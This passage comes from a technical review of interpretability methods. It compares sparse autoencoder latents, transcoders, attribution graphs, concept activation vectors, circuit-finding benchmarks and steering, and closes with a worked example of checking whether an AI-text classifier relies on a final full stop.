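faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the output measure for the full model, m(C) for the circuit alone, and m(∅) for the model with every node set to its average value. If these were 4, 2.5 and 1, the faithfulness would be (2.5 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.5.

About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the models' performance. When the nodes were neurons instead of latents, it took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Ablating a few nodes in the latent circuit destroyed the behaviour, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

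These counts favour latents for reasons that have little to do with how the models work. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, but fell less when they removed those of the attention and MLP outputs. They also scored only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words that may not occur in the test prompts. And they counted any single number in an activation as a "neuron", even in the residual stream, where individual numbers have no special role in the computation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* therefore doesn't rule out the claim in the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

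Marks and colleagues had to make their circuits much smaller to label them by hand. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", they studied a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma. They found two routes in both models. On one, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. On the other, latents that detect the end of the clause help to carry this information past "the teacher sees". The account is plausible and easy to follow, but each circuit covers only about a fifth of the behaviour (a faithfulness of 0.21).

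### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used latents to change what a classifier relies on. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. The researchers then applied a procedure they call SHIFT. They found the 67 latents with the largest effects on the classifier's accuracy and looked at the text that activated each one and the words it promoted. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero.

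They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table below, gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four on which the classifier was least accurate.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
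| Classifier that sees only similarities to concept vectors | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT used no labelled examples that separate gender from profession, yet with retraining it performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The neurons did worse, even though they were chosen using the balanced data. The researchers had also planned to judge neurons by eye, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

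However, the task turned out to be easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 10 of the 55 latents belong to the SAE on the embeddings, before the model has done anything beyond looking up each token. Ablating only these 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating the other 45. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies, without using an SAE, gave 93.7% and 89.2%.

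That last result comes from a classifier on layer 1, while SHIFT's classifier used layer 4. At layer 4, deleting the words gave 86.5%, slightly less than SHIFT. The post concludes only that this dataset can't show whether SHIFT is a good method. A harder test would need a cue that deleting a list of words can't remove, such as whether an answer is true or merely sounds agreeable.

How researchers choose the latents also matters. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to reduce demographic stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic information, choosing latents by either attribution or correlation. Ablating latents with high attributions reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions and left the recognition of names intact. For stereotypes about education, ablating the latents chosen by correlation worked better, even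 though an attribution is closer to a causal measurement.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a cross-layer version in *Circuit Tracing*. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with this version and called the result a replacement model.

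For a given prompt, they also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the original model, and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. Between one latent and the next, the model then only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so an active latent affects a later latent's encoder sum linearly.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model reads "The Colosseum is in" and a latent for Roman landmarks has a strength of 2 at "Colosseum". A head copies half of this latent's contribution to the final position, where a latent that promotes "Rome" weights what arrives by 0.8. The first latent then contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 to the second's encoder sum. If that sum is 1, the remaining 0.2 comes from other latents, tokens, errors and constants. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt's tokens through the latents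 to the logits. Researchers then prune the weak arrows and group latents with similar roles.

Because these effects are linear, the contributions are exact for the replacement model with its frozen attention. They may not hold in the original model, so researchers test them by intervening there. In the example, they would set the landmark latent to zero, run the rest of the original model and check whether the "Rome" latent weakens and the logit of "Rome" falls. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs and runs such interventions for models with published transcoders.

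In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, a result Willison highlights in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. They got a satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

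Freezing the attention leaves out why each head attends where it does, which is most of the mechanism for some tasks. On the name task, a graph would show the name mover heads copying "Mary" to the output, but not how the repeated "John" causes them to attend to "Mary".

The replacement model has gaps of its own:

- An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so any chain of causes that reaches one ends there.
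- The graph includes only latents that are active on the prompt. If one latent matters because it keeps another switched off, the second has no node, and the graph gives no sign of the connection.
- The transcoder learns to match the MLP's output, not its method. Suppose two latents always occur together in the training data and the MLP uses only the first. A transcoder could rely on the second and predict the output equally well.

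Adding the errors back makes the replacement model reproduce the original output exactly on the chosen prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Interventions can reveal a wrong account like the one in the last example, because changing the second latent in the original model would have no effect, but they can't fill in parts missing from the graph.

### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

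Researchers who study image classifiers arrived at a similar combination by another route. To avoid collecting examples by hand, they developed methods that extract concepts from the activations automatically and then rank them by importance. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the first step in all these methods is a form of dictionary learning. Each one approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

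A ≈ UVᵀ

The columns of V are the concept directions, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one image. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V. Fel and colleagues compared three of them on the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Lower is better in both columns of numbers:

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Instability |
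|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each image has exactly one concept | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | All directions are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in U or V | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes U, with few non-zero entries | not measured | not measured |

Instability is how much the directions change when you run the method on a different part of the data. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise because it reconstructs activations almost as well as principal component analysis, its concepts are much more stable, and an image can contain several of them at once.

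The network may not use every concept that helps to reconstruct its activations, such as the grass in pictures of St Bernards. The second step is therefore to attribute the network's output to the concept strengths u instead of to pixels. Researchers can use the plain gradient, as TCAV does, or integrated gradients with a baseline of zero strengths.

In the penultimate layer one can say exactly which attribution methods work. The class logit there is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, so for a reconstructed activation it equals

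y = Σ uᵢ (vᵢ · w) + b

Removing concept i lowers the logit by uᵢ(vᵢ · w). Integrated gradients, gradient times strength, and occlusion (removing each concept in turn) all give this value. Fel and colleagues prove that these methods, along with one that removes concepts at random, rank the concepts optimally under three tests that remove or add concepts. The plain gradient has no such guarantee because it ignores strength. Suppose "peel texture" has a strength of 2 and vᵢ · w = 1, while "leaf" has a strength of 0.1 and vᵢ · w = 3. Peel texture contributes 2 to the logit and leaf only 0.3, but the gradient ranks leaf first.

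The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers, where the rest of the network is not linear. It also applies to the reconstruction UVᵀ, which Fel and colleagues pass to the rest of the network instead of A. When the reconstruction error is as large as 0.57, the network may respond quite differently to UVᵀ and A. The error nodes in sparse feature circuits avoid this problem.

Because attribution gives each image its own scores, Fel and colleagues could also examine individual mistakes. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. One of the images it got wrong showed an orange, which has a similar peel.

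*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this account to concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict a list of named concepts first and then base their answer on those. Concept strengths can't be negative in these models either, so the activations that a set of concepts can produce form a cone. Researchers can therefore compare the concepts people chose with those an SAE found by comparing the two cones.

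### Concept vectors learned from latents

A person can also choose a concept and look for it in the space of SAE latents. Labroo, Qian and Knill tried this in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (August 2026), on two systems that grade language learners' spoken English. One uses BERT and takes only a transcript as input. The other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also takes the recording. They wanted to know whether attributes such as gender or first language affect the grade.

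They trained a TopK SAE on the activations of each layer they studied, and a linear classifier on the latents. The classifier's weights, d_z, form a CAV in the space of latents, and the decoder turns it into a direction in the original activation space:

d = W_d d_z / ‖W_d d_z‖

They then measured the sensitivity of the grade as 1 minus the cosine similarity between d and the gradient of the grade, averaged over speakers. A value of 1 means no sensitivity, and a value below 1 means that more of the concept raises the grade. The levels in the table belong to a European scale of language proficiency that runs from A1 to C2:

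| Concept | Layer | Ordinary CAV | CAV from latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | BERT, 20 dimensions | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Level B2 or above | BERT, 20 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| First language Dutch | BERT, 20 dimensions | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| First language Dutch | Whisper, 2,048 dimensions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Level B1 or above | Whisper, 64 dimensions | 0.88 | 1.01 |

The classifiers separated the concepts better in the latents. In three of the four layers, ordinary CAVs had failed for several first languages because the classifier put every speaker in the same group. This did not happen with latents. Part of the improvement may come from the latents having more dimensions, since Labroo and colleagues report the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers on their training data, where extra dimensions always help.

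Measured sensitivity, however, mostly moved towards 1, and Labroo and colleagues conclude that the SAE weakens the signal they were looking for. The Dutch result alone doesn't prove this. Dutch speakers scored 0.82 points higher than the others on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, so the ordinary CAV may partly have represented proficiency, and 0.92 could be more accurate than 0.52. The last row is better evidence, because a grader should be sensitive to proficiency and that sensitivity disappeared with latents.

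One possible cause is overlap between the decoder's directions. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the grade rises along (1, 0), and the classifier separates the groups by subtracting the second latent from the first. Its direction in activation space is then (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). The first latent's direction alone would give a sensitivity of 0, the strongest possible, but the combination gives 0.68. Such overlap is hard to avoid here because the SAE had 80 latents for a 20-dimensional layer.

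The values for different layers are also hard to compare, because two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.22 in 20 dimensions but only ±0.02 in 2,048. Nearly every concept will therefore score close to 1 in the larger layer. For Dutch, the ordinary CAV's similarity to the gradient was roughly twice the random level in both layers (0.48 and 0.04), which weakens the paper's conclusion that Whisper is less sensitive to such attributes than BERT. Comparing the values with those for random directions in each layer, as in TCAV's significance test, would account for the difference in dimensions.

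Labroo and colleagues suggest training the SAE to preserve the grade as well as the activation, for example by giving more weight to reconstruction errors that would change the grade.

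## Head-to-head tests and choosing a method

A CAV, a probe and an SAE latent each supply a direction in activation space. A direction that is good for detecting a concept in a text can be bad for making a language model express it, so the two abilities should be scored separately. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested such directions on both tasks. Linear probes scored 0.940 out of 1 for detection, within 0.002 of the best method, but 0.098 out of 2 for changing the output, the second-worst result.

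The methods also return different kinds of results. Activation patching can measure the effect of one component, while TCAV gives the share of a class's examples for which a concept raises the class score. Comparing the methods requires converting these results into a common form, such as a ranked list of connections or a yes-or-no detector, and some methods lose more information in the conversion than others. The fairest comparisons are therefore limited to one task.

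### Locating circuits

For circuits, the broadest comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It has four tasks: the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. Four of its five models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth to do the name task with a circuit they already knew.

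Each method ranks the model's edges by importance. The evaluators then build circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of edges to all of them, and set everything outside the circuit to its value on a paired prompt. They compute faithfulness with the formula that Marks and colleagues used, so a circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Two scores summarise the results across sizes:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
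- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.

The two scores differ in how they count harmful components. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Its CPR is then 1.5, which is better than a perfect copy of the model would score, but its CMD is 0.5, which is poor. CPR is therefore better suited to finding components that help with the task, and CMD to trying to explain everything the model does.

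The table shows some of the CMD results. For the known circuit, it gives the AUC instead, which is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. A higher AUC is better, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
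| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Exact patching measures what the other methods estimate, yet it gave the best circuit for GPT-2 small and did badly elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow, but too little data should pull the AUC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. They also suggest, in line with Hanna and colleagues, that measuring each edge alone is an imperfect way to build a circuit.

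Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average. On CMD, where lower scores are better, its lead over plain EAP is small. Across all 11 combinations of task and model, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and plain EAP 0.075. Without the name task on Qwen-2.5, plain EAP would be ahead, with 0.068 against 0.073 for EAP-IG. The case for EAP-IG is much stronger on CPR, where it beat plain EAP in all 11 combinations on the benchmark's private test set.

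The benchmark's design affects the ranking. Including a whole component counts as including all its outgoing edges, which makes methods that rank components look wasteful. Methods that corrupt edges with paired prompts also have an advantage over those that use average activations, because the test uses paired prompts. On the name task in GPT-2 small, switching EAP from paired prompts to averages raised its CMD from 0.03 to 0.29.

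The third influence is circuit size. Both scores are areas over the proportion of edges, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges determine only 1% of the score, while those with at least a fifth of the edges determine 80%. Random rankings, for example, have a CMD of about 0.75, which is the score that would result if circuits recovered nothing until they contained half the model and then improved steadily. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence about circuits small enough for a person to study, and a researcher who wants such a circuit should check faithfulness at that size.

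A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to beat these results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some examples and negative on others. They resampled the training data, discarded edges whose sign was unstable, and controlled the balance between positive and negative edges. This lowered CMD on the name task from 0.03 to 0.02 in GPT-2 small and from 0.02 to 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. But on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

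Another team averaged the scores of four methods and got a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching, but it submitted results for only three combinations of task and model. A third method, which scores whole paths from input to output, matched the best CMD on GPT-2 small (0.02) and scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner. Gains of 0.01 are also hard to interpret without error margins, because a new sample of prompts might reverse them.

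### Locating a variable

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one variable. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a one. It should carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a researcher copies only this variable from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

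For the multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The test prompts change both. Swapping in the position from the other question should therefore make the model output the letter at that position in the original question, while swapping in the letter from the other question should make it output that letter.

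Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions to swap. For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, the evaluators instead train a mask that selects which of these existing units to swap. "Neuron" here means any single number in an activation. These are results for Llama-3.1, in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What is swapped | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer | Carried one | Continent of a city |
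|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected SAE latents | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

SAE latents did no better than neurons on average for any variable that Mueller and colleagues tested them on. This counts against the idea that latents are the natural units for known variables, at least for the published SAEs they used. When the variable was the letter of the answer, every method came close to 100% in its best layer, so the averages mainly reflect how many layers a method works in.

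DAS wins partly because its training maximises the score the benchmark reports. A high score also doesn't show that the network normally uses the learned directions, the problem Makelov and colleagues raised.

A low score is ambiguous too. No method reliably found the carried one, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not compute such a variable, or may represent it non-linearly. Between the preprint of *MIB* (2025) and the conference version, the average Gemma-2 score for this variable also rose from 31% to 56% for DAS and from 33% to 42% for neurons.

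In the shared task, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. For the continent of a city in Llama-3.1, a simple version raised the average from 75% to 84%, and a more flexible one raised it to 83%. The simple version did not help with the carried one (53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS). Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method, like a powerful probe, can find almost any variable, even one the model does not have.

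### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE latents with ordinary activations on 113 classification tasks, including recognising basketball players by name, judging whether one sentence implies another, and identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of the text, found the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the activations themselves, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

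With so many SAEs and settings, some SAE probe will win on many test sets by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task without using the test data. They picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first choosing from the five ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes added. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

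The researchers tested SAE probes on poor data, where SAEs might be expected to help most because each latent is supposed to represent one concept already. Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples, or with one class up to 19 times as common as the other. SAE probes generally did worse than logistic regression when up to half the examples had random wrong labels, or when the test used a different kind of text from the training data.

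One failure was a latent for the phrase "living room", which had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase at all, so it represented the English words rather than the idea.

An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. The Anthropic study took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against classifiers that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens.

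*AxBench* tests detection on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from published labels of SAE latents, so every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. For each one, a language model wrote texts with and without the concept, including test texts that use a related word in a different sense. The methods that need training had 144 examples per concept. These are the average AUCs over two layers in each model:

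| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 |

Choosing the SAE's latent by its performance instead of its label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the poor result therefore comes from the labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. The test is also fairly easy, because a method based on word counts scores 0.914 without using the model's activations. Differences among the top methods are therefore weak evidence of how well each one reads a model's internal representation of a concept.

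The low score for integrated gradients is not a fair assessment of the method. Wu and colleagues turned it into a detector by training a classifier on the activations, attributing the classifier's output to the tokens, and using the attributions to measure how strongly the concept was present. But attributions need not be higher for texts that contain the concept.

### Detecting a concept and testing its influence

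The top two methods in the table are also the two usual ways of computing a CAV. The results therefore support using CAVs as detectors, which take the dot product of the CAV with the activation. They don't test TCAV, which computes a sensitivity by taking the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of a class score. In the saturated clean state of the toy network, for example, a CAV of (1, 0) gives a detection score of 1 but a sensitivity of 0.

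*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that when a CAV is used to detect a concept, most tokens belonging to the concept can't be told apart from other tokens by their dot product with the CAV. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the image patches that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the patches that did not. But most images with the concept had at least one patch that scored that high, so Goldberg and colleagues use the highest-scoring tokens to decide whether a text or image contains the concept.

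They compared this with other ways of combining the tokens and with asking the model directly. The F1 scores below are for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, with linear classifiers as the concept vectors. F1 combines the share of a method's detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Highest-scoring tokens | Average of all tokens | Asking the model |
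|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The first two columns of scores use the same vectors, so the gains come entirely from how the tokens are combined. When two studies rank concept vectors differently, how each one combined tokens is worth checking before the vectors themselves.

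None of these three comparisons compares TCAV scores with a test of influence based on SAE latents. The closest is Labroo and colleagues' study of speaking tests, which compared how sensitive grades were to changes along ordinary CAVs and along CAVs built from latents. The study had no known right answer, so we can't tell which was more accurate. A proper comparison would need networks in which researchers control how much the output depends on a concept, like those Kim and colleagues trained on captioned images.

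### Changing outputs

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes, to make the text express a concept. In *AxBench*, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method is used to bring in the concept. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question.

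How strongly to push is a separate choice. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half:

| Method | Steering score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.157 |
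| Linear probe | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering, and it also detected concepts well (0.938). A single direction can therefore do both, but one trained only to detect may not steer.

The gap between the difference of means and the probe is consistent with the earlier example of stripes and brightness, where the classifier's direction separated the groups well but did not match the change that stripes make. Choosing SAE latents that were better at detection didn't help with steering either.

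Steering more strongly made the model worse at following instructions with every method. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found a similar trade-off between control and the model's other abilities, including *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2025), by Bhalla, Srinivas and others. Steering results should therefore include a measure of how much the model's other abilities declined and a baseline that uses a prompt to request the same behavior.

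The result for SAEs may depend heavily on how researchers choose the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label latents and report scores close to LoRA's on the same benchmark. They call this a partial rebuttal. It shows SAEs contain better steering directions than the published labels indicate. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and using supervision removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they need no labelled examples.

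According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team responded to the detection and steering results in 2025 by announcing that it would put less effort into SAEs.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovery and explain why SAEs should be expected to lose tests that specify the concept in advance. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information about a text than the original activation, so a classifier trained on the SAE's latents starts at a disadvantage. Developers have also trained language models to follow instructions, so prompting is well suited to getting a model to mention a bridge.

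The discovered concepts can be familiar, as long as the researcher could not have named them as the answer. The argument for using SAEs for discovery is sound, since a poor score for detecting basketball players doesn't show that an SAE is poor at suggesting what to look for. But the argument doesn't show whether SAEs are better at this than other methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence that an SAE can expose flaws in a dataset that nobody was looking for. One of their tasks was to tell human writing from text by ChatGPT. A single SAE latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then looked at the last token of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

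They later got the same clue without an SAE. They ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that its highest scores were on punctuation. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE latent seemed to conflict with many of the labels, and three language models, voting together, marked 25% of the labels as wrong. Here too, logistic regression also pointed to mislabelled sentences.

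This shows that the SAE was not necessary, but not that the two approaches are equally good at discovery. The researchers already knew what the simpler check should find when they ran it, which makes a cue easier to spot. They also acknowledge that latents can separate several independent cues, whereas a classifier gives only one combined score. A fairer test would be to plant cues in datasets, give SAEs to one group of researchers and simpler tools to another, and count how many cues each group found in the same time.

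The labels also limit discovery. A latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone reading a list of labels would have passed over it. Absorption adds misses that even an accurate label doesn't reveal.

Removing a suspicious latent won't necessarily fix the classifier, either. For three tasks where SAE probes did badly on a new kind of text, Kantamneni and colleagues used a language model to rank the latents by relevance, then dropped the irrelevant ones. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were far smaller than the probes' losses, and the "living room" latent failed on French even though it was relevant.

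The evidence supports using an SAE as a source of suggestions, alongside simpler sources such as the tokens that a classifier scores highest, but it does not justify treating a missing latent as evidence that a network lacks a concept.

### Choosing a method

| Task | First method | Confirming test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the components behind a difference between two prompts | Attribution patching, or EAP-IG for edges | Patch the top candidates exactly, then corrupt everything else at once | Other prompts would reveal other components |
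| Locate a variable in a hypothesis about the network | DAS | Compare with patching the whole activation at the same site, on new prompts | The learned direction works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use |
| Explain one prediction by its input features | Integrated gradients with several baselines | Replace the highlighted features with realistic alternatives | The baseline determines the answer |
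| Detect a known concept | Linear probe or difference of means | Test on texts or images with the usual surroundings but not the concept | The detector responds to something that accompanies the concept |
| Test whether a named concept influences a class | TCAV at several layers | Change the concept in the input, or take finite steps along the CAV | The CAV represents something else |
| Make a model express a concept | Prompting, then fine-tuning | Rate new outputs for the concept, the instruction and fluency | Stronger control harms other abilities |
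| Find concepts or cues nobody has suggested | SAE latents, together with the classifier's highest-scoring tokens | Test each suggestion on new data without using the latent | Wrong labels and missing latents |

Suppose a company uses a classifier to flag essays written by ChatGPT, and somebody suspects the classifier relies on a superficial cue. The classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's activation at the last token, as in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment.

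If the suspicion is already specific, for instance that the final full stop matters, no SAE is needed. The quickest test is to edit the essays:

1. Take human essays that end without a full stop, add one, and record how many more the classifier flags. Remove the full stop from ChatGPT essays and do the reverse.
2. Make an equally small edit elsewhere, such as adding a comma in the first paragraph, to see how much any change affects the result.
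3. Compare the two effects. If the full stop raises the share of flagged human essays from 20% to 55% (made-up figures) and the comma raises it to 21%, the classifier relies on the ending.

TCAV would be a poor choice here, because with a linear classifier its score can only be 0 or 1. Integrated gradients could show whether the full stop matters in a particular essay, but the edit measures its effect directly and across the whole dataset.

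If nobody knows what the cue might be, the company has to search for it first. It can list the latents that differ most between the two groups of essays and read the passages that activate them. It should also run the classifier over unrelated text and look at the highest-scoring tokens. Both methods led to punctuation in Kantamneni and colleagues' data. Counting the last tokens in each group then shows whether the data contain the cue. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 also shows that the data contain it, but the edits are needed to show whether the classifier uses it.

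This classifier uses only the last token's activation, so a final full stop directly changes its input. To fix this, the company could strip the endings from all the essays, retrain the classifier on an average over many tokens, and test it on essays from both groups with matching endings. If accuracy then drops to near 50%, the original classifier had probably learned little beyond how the files ended. If accuracy stays high, the company should repeat the search, because the new classifier may now rely on a different cue.
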